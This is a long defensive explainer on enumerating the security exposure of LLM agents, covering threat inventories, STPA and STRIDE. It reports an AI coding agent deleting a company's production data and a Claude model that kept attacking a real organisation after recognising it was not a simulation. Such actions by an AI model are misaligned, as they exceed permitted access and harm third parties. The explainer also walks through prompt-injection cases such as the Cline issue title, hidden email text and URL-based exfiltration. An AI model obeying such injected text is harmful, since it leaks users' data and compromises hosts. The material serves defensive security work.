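# Enumerating the Security Exposure of LLM Agents with Privileged Actions

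## What makes an LLM agent exposed

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The software gives the model tools, which are functions such as reading a web page, sending an email or running a command. Such agents write code, answer mail and sort bug reports. They read text that strangers wrote, and they act with the permissions of whoever runs them. A stranger whose text can steer the model can therefore use permissions they were never given. Enumerating an agent's security exposure means listing every route by which this could happen, and every route by which the agent could do similar harm by mistake.

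### The loop and the context

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user and no further tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The model produces only text, and any effects on files, networks and bank accounts come from software that acts on that text.

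The context is all the text the model sees when it chooses its next action. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) includes in it the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool calls made so far and their results. Nothing in the basic loop removes a passage once the agent has read it. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a web page fetched at the third step is still present at the thirtieth. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, which could still contain text written by a stranger.

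Some agents also keep long-term memory, a store of notes that outlasts the session. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) points out that an attacker who inserts a false record into that store can affect what the agent does much later.

### Data and instructions in one stream

Codex gives each item in the initial prompt a role, which indicates how much weight the item should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. A low-priority item can still influence the output, and nothing in a language model reliably prevents this.

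A comparison with databases makes the reason clearer. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values to the database separately, so that the database never executes a value. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models allow no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, without distinguishing commands from values. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour their own instructions or by marking outside text as data. Filters that look for known attack phrases help less, because an attacker can keep rewording them. David C concludes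 that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. This is a hedged judgement about how current models work, but a designer would need a reason to assume otherwise.

The most important kind of prompt injection for agents is indirect, where someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads and the model follows them. In David C's example, a job applicant hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate. The applicant can do this without access to the system.

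An attacker may not need to write an instruction to the agent. Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to look up the installation guide for a program and follow it. The agent finds a guide in a fake repository and runs its commands, which install the attacker's script. Because the user asked the agent to follow the guide, a scan for text that tries to override the user would have little to detect. In their other example, the agent summarises a news page and emails the summary, which includes a phishing link from the page. For an enumeration, whether a stranger's text can reach the context therefore matters more than whether it looks like a command.

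Agents now on the market still have this problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One of the targets was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

### The confused deputy

The resulting problem, known in computer security as the confused deputy, long predates language models. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

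Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the administrators who installed it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. The code had been correct until the administrators added the extra permission. He adds that someone could have noticed the danger at that moment only by examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses that capability instead of its own authority to write the file.

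An LLM agent is harder to fix because any passage in its context may have contributed to a tool call, and the software that receives the call cannot tell from it whose instructions led to it. Kim and colleagues observe that agents by default operate as a single principal, with one identity and one set of permissions, and can call any tool at any time. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that the worst case to plan for is equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the tools.

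Firm limits therefore have to come from the software around the model. David C endorses the principle that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. Kim and colleagues built a system along similar lines, with a restricted agent for untrusted data and a separate one for trusted data. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks under attack, it reduced the rate of successful attacks to zero and raised a combined score for usefulness and security from 27.84% to 55.67%. So an agent can have some defence even if its model can be confused. But a score of 55.67% leaves much room for improvement, and many deployed agents have no such separation.

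### An issue title and a software release

Cline, an open-source coding tool, had an unprotected agent of this kind. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an automated GitHub workflow in which Anthropic's model Claude read and sorted each new issue, or public bug report. In *Post-mortem*, the company's account of what happened, Rizwan (2026) states that any GitHub user could open an issue and that the model could run shell commands. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt.

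The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act on the report. His *Clinejection* describes tests in a copy of the repository, where the model ran his planted command on every attempt.

The workflow's own permissions only let it read the repository and write to issues, so a reviewer who checked only those would have missed a way to tamper with Cline's nightly releases. GitHub let the workflow share a cache, a store of files kept to speed up later runs, with the workflow that published those releases. The nightly workflow loaded software components from the cache and held the publishing credentials. Someone able to run commands in the sorting workflow could push the genuine components out of the cache, leave altered ones in their place and wait for the next release to load them.

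Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered from a public archive an issue that an unknown account had opened on 28 January, before Khan went public on 9 February. The issue's title contained an instruction to install a package, apparently copied from Khan's publicly visible tests. Cline removed the workflow within half an hour of Khan's disclosure and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install the program. On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate and legitimate AI agent. The altered version stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a figure of roughly 4,000 downloads. Rizwan reports that nobody gained access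 to user data.

The claim that the attacker got in through the issue rests on inference. Khan saw failures in the nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February that were consistent with a poisoned cache, but he said it was unclear where the intruder started. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with the workflow but doesn't state how the token was actually taken. Bargury is highly confident that the issue was the way in, although the files it pointed to are gone. The AI Incident Database entry qualifies its account with "reportedly". The timing and the recovered title make Bargury's reading by far the most likely. Nobody disputes that an attacker could have got in this way, and Rizwan compares the arrangement to giving every GitHub user a shell.

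### Exposure, threat and vulnerability

The issue title was an untrusted input, meaning text that reaches the context and that someone outside the system's trust can write or alter. Running a shell command on it was a privileged action, meaning one that uses authority the attacker lacks and has an effect outside the model's text. Kim and colleagues define privileged actions more broadly and include reading the user's email. The narrower definition separates access from harm, because a private file that has entered the context has not yet been sent anywhere, even if reading it is a necessary step towards a leak. A consequence is the harm to an asset that a privileged action can cause, which in Cline's case was an unauthorised release.

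Trust boundaries lie between input and consequence. They are the points where data or control passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. In their survey *SoK*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) stress the point where outside content enters the context and the point where the model's output reaches software that will execute it. Wibowo and Polyzos treat every memory store as another trust boundary. Cline's shared cache was also one, though apparently nobody had marked it as one.

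A guard is a check on such a route, for example an allowlist (a list of the only permitted values), a sandbox that confines what a command can touch, or approval by a person. Guards protect only what they are attached to. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

A chain is one complete route from an input, through the model and a privileged action, to a consequence. An agent's exposure is the set of all chains by which untrusted input, or the agent's own error, can lead to a consequence. A threat is something that someone might do, and a vulnerability is a flaw that someone has confirmed. At Cline, the threat that strangers would plant instructions in bug reports existed regardless of the project's design. The exposure began when the workflow went live on 21 December, even if nobody knew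 about it. Khan confirmed the vulnerability by testing it successfully. Removing the workflow closed the route to newcomers, but someone could still use the stolen token to do damage eight days later.

An analyst can therefore work out an agent's exposure from its design before running any attacks, but the list will include chains that the model would usually refuse to complete. Dehghantanha's survey accepts this drawback and tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This seems the right default for a list, because the model's tendency to refuse can change with a rewording or a new model version.

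Errors belong on the list too. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that a hallucination, a plausible but false output, becomes a mistaken payment or a corrupted database once an agent acts on it. A search that starts from attackers will miss these errors because no attacker is involved.

### The office assistant

An invented office assistant is a small enough example to work through in full. It reads inbound email and web pages, which strangers can write. It also reads private files and keeps notes in long-term memory. It can send email to any address, run shell commands, and pay invoices once a person approves them. The shell has no payment credential, so a shell command cannot by itself pay anyone. The possible harms are disclosure of private files, compromise of the host (the computer the assistant runs on), and loss of money.

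Radware's *ShadowLeak* documents a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that arose when a user had connected it to Gmail and web browsing. One crafted email, with instructions hidden in tiny or white-on-white text, made the agent leak data from the inbox without any action by the user.

A complete enumeration of the assistant's exposure would list every chain and, for each one, its preconditions, the guards along it and the harm it leads to. Four example entries follow.

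| Chain | Preconditions | Guard | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email leads the assistant to read a private file and mail it out | The assistant opens the email; the model acts on it; the file is within reach | None | Private files disclosed |
| A web page leads the assistant to run a shell command | A task brings the assistant to the page; the model adopts the command | None | Host compromised |
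| A false invoice arrives by email and the assistant submits it for payment | The model takes the invoice as genuine; the approver does too | Human approval | Money lost |
| The assistant attaches the wrong file to a routine email | The model makes a mistake; no attacker is needed | None | Private files disclosed |

The preconditions show where a chain could be stopped, and the guard column shows whether anything is in place to stop it. Approval in the third entry helps only if the approver can see what is wrong with the invoice.

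Filling in the rest takes care, even for a small example. Two kinds of outside text and three actions make six pairs, and each pair has a delayed variant, in which the text is saved in the assistant's notes and takes effect in a later session. The designer may also overlook an input entirely. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a demonstration by the security firm Check Point in which the planted instructions sat in the descriptive data of an internal software repository. ChatGPT's supposedly separate work environments could all read and write that data. Once a prompt or shared conversation had directed the victim's agent to look there, it fetched the victim's Gmail data and passed it to the attacker's session. A designer who listed only email, web pages and files as inputs could not have traced this path from the list. OpenAI has since closed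 it.

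## Listing what the agent can read, do and damage

To find every chain, an analyst first needs an inventory of the text an agent reads, the actions it can take and the things those actions can damage. The methods for finding chains all work from this inventory, so they can't find a chain that passes through a component missing from it. The inventory has six parts: inputs, stores, tools, credentials, guards and assets.

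### Building the inventory

The running system is better evidence than its documentation, which may describe only what someone meant to build. The tool list that the software sends to the model, the accounts it signs in with and the network rules on its machine show what the agent can do today.

The list of inputs covers every source of text that can reach the agent's context and who can write to each one. Anyone who knows an inbox's address can write to it, and anyone who can send an invitation can write to a calendar. Tools also supply inputs. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries warn that a tool may return arbitrary instructions to the model. They add that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A tool's description is therefore also an input, and whoever publishes the tool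 can write it.

To work out who can write to a source, an analyst can go through the five types of attacker in Dehghantanha's survey: an outsider who talks to the agent directly, someone who controls content it reads, someone who tampers with its components, an insider, and someone who has taken over a connected service. The last is easy to forget, but someone who has taken over an accounting system, for example, could falsify the records the agent reads from it.

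Stores keep text or files from one run to the next, and include long-term memory, caches and shared folders. The analyst records what writes to each store and what reads from it, because a store can carry a stranger's text to a place where nobody expects it. If the office assistant saves an email attachment among the private files, the attachment's text still comes from a stranger. At Cline, the relevant store was a cache shared between two workflows.

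Each function in a tool needs its own row, listing every parameter. For each parameter, the analyst notes whether the model chooses the value and whether it leaves the machine. The entry "sends email" is too coarse, because private data could leave in the subject, the body or an attachment, and the recipient field determines who gets it. In a large codebase, programs that scan for sensitive operations can supply many of these rows.

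Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that the tools use. For each one, the analyst should record everything the issuing service would let the holder do. Heise's *AI agent deletes data* describes how a Cursor coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted a large part of the company's important data from the previous three months, including production data. The agent used a token that PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains at its hosting provider, Railway. The token could also delete storage volumes, and PocketOS says it saw no warning of this when it created the token. An inventory that listed the token only under "domain management" would have omitted this permission. The provider's documentation may list everything a token permits. If it doesn't, the analyst can use a test account to try operations that the token should not allow.

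The inventory should state which calls each guard covers, whether it acts before or after the call takes effect, and who maintains it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to piece together the controls around a generic AI developer's internal coding agent. The documents described command allowlists and sandboxes but did not identify who writes the policy each one enforces, though the companies may well have such people. If nobody maintains an allowlist, it will gradually stop matching what the agent does. The paper also questions whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay can keep pace with an agent. An alert half an hour after an email is sent can help the investigation but can't stop the leak.

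Assets are whatever the owner would mind losing. Dehghantanha's survey includes private data, credentials, the machines themselves and cloud resources, since an attacker can run up a bill. The office assistant's inventory has only the three harms already named. Its tools look like this:

| Tool | What the model chooses | Effect outside the model's text | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | The message | None, but a stranger's text enters the context | None |
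| Fetch web page | The address | A request goes to a web server, and a stranger's text enters the context | None |
| Read private file | The file | None, but private data enters the context | None |
| Write note | The text | The note stays for later sessions | None |
| Send email | Recipient, subject, body, attachments | A message leaves the organisation | None |
| Run shell command | The whole command | Anything the host account permits | None |
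| Pay invoice | Payee, amount, reference | Money moves | Human approval |

### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

Some of these powers may be unnecessary. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, calls this problem excessive agency and includes it in its ranked list of risks for LLM applications. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever caused that output. The definition therefore covers mistakes as well as attacks. OWASP traces the problem to three root causes.

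Excessive functionality means that the agent has functions its job does not require. In OWASP's example, a developer needs an agent to read documents and installs an extension that can also modify and delete them. Excessive permissions means that a function runs under an account with more access than the function needs. A tool that only needs to read a database might sign in with an account that can also change and delete records. Excessive autonomy means that a high-impact action takes effect without independent approval, as when an extension deletes a user's documents without the user's confirmation.

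Each of the three root causes has a different fix. OWASP describes an assistant that summarises incoming mail through a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. The developer could choose a plugin that only reads mail, sign in to the mail service with read-only access, or make the user press "send" on every draft. OWASP also suggests logging and rate limits, but only to reduce the damage.

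The office assistant may have all three kinds of excess, depending on its job. If its users need the shell only to convert documents, a conversion tool would be enough, and the rest of the shell is excessive functionality. If it needs one project's files but its account can open everyone's files, it has excessive permissions. It sends email and runs commands without anyone's approval, which is a great deal of autonomy. Payments need approval, but the payment account may still have excessive permissions if it can pay any amount to any payee.

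This classification helps a designer decide what to remove, but it is less reliable for deciding what to list, because whether an action is "excessive" depends on the agent's job. An assistant that answers new customers has to write to unfamiliar addresses, so that permission is not excessive, but a stranger's email can still lead it to leak a file. The analyst should list the action whether or not it is excessive.

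### A fetch also sends data

The web fetch can send data out as well as read it, although its name suggests only reading. To fetch a page, the assistant must send the page's full address to a web server, whose owner can log it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can exploit this. Planted text causes the model to request an address on the attacker's site that contains private data, such as a document title. The user may notice nothing, because loading an embedded image or previewing a link is enough to send the request.

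The fetch is therefore a privileged action whenever the address contains something the attacker could not otherwise read. A list of trusted sites offers only partial protection, since a trusted site may redirect the request to a site not on the list. OpenAI's agents automatically load an address only if an independent crawler with no access to users' conversations has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, the agent tries a different site or the user sees a warning.

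This guards strongly against the obvious version of the leak, but OpenAI does not claim that it makes the fetched page trustworthy. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher suggests also stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, but says a limited leak would still be possible.

Searches can leak data too, because the query leaves the machine. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the company applies the same mechanism to searches in its Deep Research agent. The office assistant's fetch has no such guard. For every tool, the analyst should ask whether a value the model chooses goes somewhere a stranger could see it.

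### Ten direct chains

The analyst can now link each action to the harms it can directly cause. Email can disclose private files, the shell can disclose them or compromise the host, and a payment can lose money. The analyst does not link the shell to lost money because the shell has no payment credential.

Each of the assistant's two untrusted inputs, email and web pages, can lead to any of the four links, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 direct chains. The fetch adds a fifth link, also to disclosure, which raises the total to 2 × 5 = 10.

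| Chain | Untrusted input | Privileged action | Harm | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email | Send email containing private data | Private files disclosed | None |
| 2 | Web page | Send email containing private data | Private files disclosed | None |
| 3 | Email | Run a command that uploads private files | Private files disclosed | None |
| 4 | Web page | Run a command that uploads private files | Private files disclosed | None |
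| 5 | Email | Run a command that installs hostile software | Host compromised | None |
| 6 | Web page | Run a command that installs hostile software | Host compromised | None |
| 7 | Email | Pay a false invoice | Money lost | Human approval |
| 8 | Web page | Pay a false invoice | Money lost | Human approval |
| 9 | Email | Fetch an address containing private data | Private files disclosed | None |
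| 10 | Web page | Fetch an address containing private data | Private files disclosed | None |

Six of the ten chains end in disclosure. Requiring human approval for outgoing email would stop chains 1 and 2 at best, leaving the other four open. A designer who left the fetch out of the inventory would have counted only two of the six.

The total assumes that the shell can read the private files and connect to the internet, and that the fetch tool can reach only public sites. If the fetch tool could also reach machines inside the office network, the table would need more entries, because an outsider could use the tool to send requests to those machines. The table also leaves out harm that depends on another person's decision, such as an email that persuades a colleague to pay a bill by hand. An analyst could reasonably include that case, but it is important to record the choice.

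Counting the delayed variants that pass through the assistant's notes would double the total to 20. The multiplication is valid because the assistant puts everything into one context. If its designer kept web text away from the part of the agent that runs commands, chains 4 and 6 would disappear.

### Harm without an attacker

All ten chains start with a stranger, but the assistant can cause the same harms through its own errors. Safety engineers in fields such as aviation find such cases with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA treats a system as a set of controllers that issue commands, called control actions, to the processes below them and receive feedback. In this model, an accident can result from the way the parts interact, even if none has broken.

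Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. A hazard is a state of the system from which a loss can follow. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

1. The controller does not provide it when it is needed.
2. The controller provides it when it causes a hazard.
3. The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
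4. The action stops too soon or lasts too long.

In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's automatic braking system can cause an accident in four ways: by failing to brake after landing, braking during a normal take-off, braking late, or releasing the brakes too soon. The fourth way applies only to actions that have a duration.

The office assistant's shell is a good tool to try this on, because some commands finish immediately and others start programs that keep running. Suppose a user has asked the assistant to keep the host up to date and share a file with a colleague over the network.

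| Way the action becomes unsafe | Example with the shell | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The assistant does not install a security update while the host is running a program with a known flaw | Host compromised |
| Provided | The assistant shares a whole folder while it contains other private files | Private files disclosed |
| Wrong time or order | The assistant starts the file-sharing program before it sets a password | Private files disclosed |
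| Wrong duration | The assistant leaves the program running after the colleague has downloaded the file | Private files disclosed |

Leveson and Thomas ask for five parts in each entry: the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the context and a link to the hazard. The context matters most, because sharing files is not dangerous in itself and engineers would not have included an action that was always unsafe. A phrase such as "while it contains other private files" gives the condition that a guard would have to check.

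They also insist that an entry stay on the list even when a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard may fail. For the same reason, chains 7 and 8 stay in the table even though a person approves payments.

An analyst who starts from hostile text would probably overlook the missing security update. But an attacker could cause it too, for instance with an email telling the assistant to postpone updates. So analyzing errors can add to the list of attacks.

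Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to agents that use tools. Their example is a calendar agent with tools to list events, change an event and send an email. A user books a treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting and agrees to move the meeting. The agent moves it and sends colleagues a notification email that reveals the medical appointment. This leak happens without an attacker and with all three tools working correctly.

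The analysis starts with the people affected, including those who never use the agent. For a calendar agent, these include the other people invited to a meeting. The analyst lists what each person values and the corresponding losses, such as a leak for a user who values privacy or a late notification for attendees who value timely news. The analyst then identifies the agent behaviours that could cause each loss, decides which losses are important enough to address, and writes requirements for them. These requirements become rules precise enough for software to enforce at each tool call. One rule forbids the calendar agent from sending any email that contains data private from its recipient. Another requires it to email each attendee after every change to an event, which guards against the agent failing to notify them.

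To apply such rules, the software must be able to identify private data. Doshi and colleagues want every tool to declare its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and the trust level of its output. These would also make good columns in an inventory. They tested this on a logical model of the agent, using a program that searches all possible runs up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks without the rules, but none with the rules in force.

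That result is encouraging, but it is about a small model, and in a real agent the guarantee would depend on correct labels. Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow agent because precise requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose one. The office assistant has a shell and could be asked to do almost anything, so its list of unsafe actions will be less complete.

The results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to their hypothetical coding agent and expect that other analysts would draw the boundaries differently and find different hazards. They see this as normal for the method, which at least records the judgements so that others can check them. A language model can do some of the work, but it may introduce its own errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents such a tool and applies STPA to the tool itself, on the grounds that it is also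 relevant to safety.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a reason to keep an entry on the list even if the model refused to do anything similar in a chat. In its experiments, models that had complied fully with the rules in text-only settings could turn to high-risk behaviour once they had tools. Guards sometimes prevented the harm while the models kept attempting violations, so blocked attempts are worth logging. The experiments covered only one simulated domain, and the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

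### How inventories fail

Shared service accounts are a common source of wrong entries. OWASP gives the example of an extension that reads the current user's documents but signs in with a privileged account that can open every user's. The credential's row should list access to everyone's documents, even though the tool's row would list only the current user's. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a similar case in which a procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted identity carried out every action. The agencies recommend a separate identity for each agent, with its own keys, and a register that staff regularly compare with the agents actually running.

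General-purpose tools pose a different problem because one row can stand for thousands of actions. OWASP advises replacing a shell with a specific tool where possible, such as one that only writes files. If the shell has to stay, its row should cover everything the host account can reach, including any credentials stored on the machine. The agencies imagine an update agent with write access across the file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. An inventory that listed the tool only as "installs patches" would not have shown that the agent could delete the logs.

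Some agents acquire tools while they are running. Many connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that makes new tools easy to add. Doshi and colleagues point out that MCP's descriptions of what a tool does are minimal and optional, and that MCP's own guidance is to treat tools as untrusted. The analyst therefore cannot fill in a tool's row from its own description.

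Permissions can go out of date in the same way. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent checks a scheduling component's access only at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on that check and carries out sensitive account operations. The agencies recommend an allowlist of tools and versions, and fresh authorisation for each action. The allowlist at least prevents a tool that is missing from the inventory from running.

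The hardest error to notice is a safeguard that everyone wrongly believes is in place. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in exercises where a model has to break into a fictional target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The prompt had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were in fact connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, and neither company knew.

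The earliest incidents dated from April, so the false assumption lasted about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything either. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, though one of the three models continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Either way, an inventory should list isolation as a guard only if someone has tried and failed to connect to the outside from that machine.

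In a real deployment, the claim that the office assistant's shell holds no payment credential would also need to be checked. Someone would have to search the host's files, environment variables and saved browser sessions for anything the payment service accepts. If they found a usable credential, the shell would gain a link to lost money, and the table would gain two chains that bypass the human approver.

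## Checking the agent against threat lists

The ten chains cover only what the analyst put in the inventory. Reviewers commonly look for omissions by checking the agent against a flat threat list, a catalogue of threat categories with no links between them. For each category, the reviewer decides whether it could apply to the system, writes down how, and notes any existing guard.

### STRIDE and the data-flow diagram

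Microsoft's STRIDE is a popular threat list for software in general. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) divides a STRIDE review into four steps. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram, matches each element of the diagram with threat categories, looks for concrete threats under each match, and documents them.

A data-flow diagram shows how information moves through a system. Its elements are external entities (people and outside systems), processes (running software), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. The analyst also writes down assumptions, such as whether an attacker can listen in on the network, because these assumptions determine which threats are possible.

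| Category | Meaning | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone impersonates a legitimate user or program | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Someone modifies data or other resources without permission | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny having carried out an action | External entities, processes |
| Information disclosure | Someone obtains private information | Processes, data stores, data flows |
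| Denial of service | Someone makes a resource unavailable to its users | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access to protected resources | Processes |

The reference book on STRIDE adds checklists of concrete threats for these matches, with up to 16 threats for information disclosure and up to 20 for denial of service. An analyst can later use the findings to build attack trees, diagrams that break down a single attacker's goal.

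Analysts can apply the categories in two ways. In STRIDE per element, the analyst examines each element in isolation, for example by checking the flow of outgoing email for tampering, disclosure and denial of service. In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst examines a pair of elements together with the data that passes between them, such as the assistant sending an email to a customer. This makes it easier to ask whether that customer should receive that data. But an interaction is only one step of an attack, and some practitioners want techniques that follow a scenario through all the components involved.

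### Running STRIDE on the office assistant

A data-flow diagram of the office assistant has five external entities: the user, the person who approves payments, the people who exchange email with the assistant, websites, and the payment service. The assistant and the shell are processes, and the private files and the notes are data stores. If each two-way connection counts as one flow, the assistant has a flow to each of the other eight elements. The shell has two more, to the private files and to websites, for a total of ten.

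A per-element review therefore takes (5 × 2) + (2 × 6) + (2 × 3) + (10 × 3) = 58 checks. The table gives one example finding for each category.

| Category | Example finding | Element | Related chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger poses as a supplier and presents a false invoice | Email correspondents, websites | 7, 8 |
| Tampering | A stranger's text ends up in the notes | Notes | The delayed variants |
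| Repudiation | Nobody can establish whose text led to a command | Assistant | None |
| Information disclosure | Private data leaves in an email, a web address or an upload | Flows to correspondents and websites | 1–4, 9, 10 |
| Denial of service | A flood of email keeps the assistant from its work | Assistant | None |
| Elevation of privilege | A stranger's text leads to a command that installs hostile software | Shell | 5, 6 |

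All six categories apply, and each of the ten chains relates to at least one finding, but none of the findings is a complete chain. For example, disclosure through outgoing email includes the action and the harm in chains 1 and 2 but not the source of the instruction.

Reviewing each interaction gets closer. Chains 5 and 6 each involve two interactions, because a stranger's text reaches the assistant and the assistant then sends a command to the shell. Chain 1 involves three: receiving an email, reading a private file and sending an email. Chains 3 and 4 involve four, because the shell also reads and uploads the files. The analyst examines each interaction but still has to notice that they connect.

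The repudiation and denial-of-service findings don't lead to any of the three harms in the inventory, so the owner has to decide whether the inventory is complete.

### Lists written for AI

STRIDE has no category for prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text as an instruction. An analyst can put it under tampering or elevation of privilege, but must already have thought of it. Several organisations have written threat lists that include it.

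| List | Edition | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2026 edition, August 2026 | Ten ranked risks of applications that use a language model |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 2026 edition, December 2025 | Ten risks of agents |
| OWASP agentic Threats and Mitigations | Version 1.1, December 2025 | A taxonomy of threats to agents, aligned with the agentic Top 10 |
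| MITRE ATLAS | Release 2026.07 | Attack techniques, grouped by the attacker's aim |
| MAESTRO | February 2025 | Threats to each of seven layers, and threats that cross layers |

OWASP (2026) published the new edition of its LLM list on 3 August. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. The remaining entries, in order, are supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (attackers running up computing costs), misinformation, hidden context exposure (leaks of standing instructions or tool descriptions), weaknesses in the indexes a model uses to look up documents, and improper output handling.

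OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a vote by practitioners and the rest on recorded incidents, a source it had not used before. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP says teams defend hard against it, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because an uncommon threat would also leave few records. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked low in the vote but high in the incident record.

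The rankings can help an organisation decide where to spend money. They are less useful for enumeration, because a risk that is rare across the industry may still be present in the office assistant.

The LLM list covers a model as one component of an application. OWASP (2025) released the separate agentic list for models that act through tools and keep memory between sessions, along with a minor update to its agentic Threats and Mitigations taxonomy. The agentic list introduces "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

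ATLAS is a much longer list, in which MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues attackers' techniques. It groups them under tactics, which are the aims they serve, such as gaining access to a model. Version 5.0.0 had 66 techniques under 15 tactics, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Release 2026.05 had roughly 101 under 16 tactics, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, and MITRE's data file has since reached release 2026.07. Techniques added in 2025 included poisoning an agent's memory or a conversation thread.

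MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real attack. A reviewer can use these grades to set priorities, though attackers may use a technique next year that is only feasible today.

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduces MAESTRO, which divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers:

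1. Foundation models
2. Data operations, including stored documents and databases
3. Agent frameworks, the software used to build agents
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability, including logs and monitoring
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the others
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other applications

The analyst assigns the system's parts to these layers, goes through the threats listed for each, and then looks for threats that cross layers. The next steps are risk assessment, defence planning and continued monitoring. Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but faults it for leaving out attacks on machine learning, unpredictable behaviour and interactions between agents. The criticism is partly fair. STRIDE's tampering category can include poisoned training data, for example, but nothing in it would lead an analyst who has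 never heard of data poisoning to look for it.

### Running an agentic list on the office assistant

OWASP's agentic list takes only ten checks, because the reviewer applies each entry once to the whole system.

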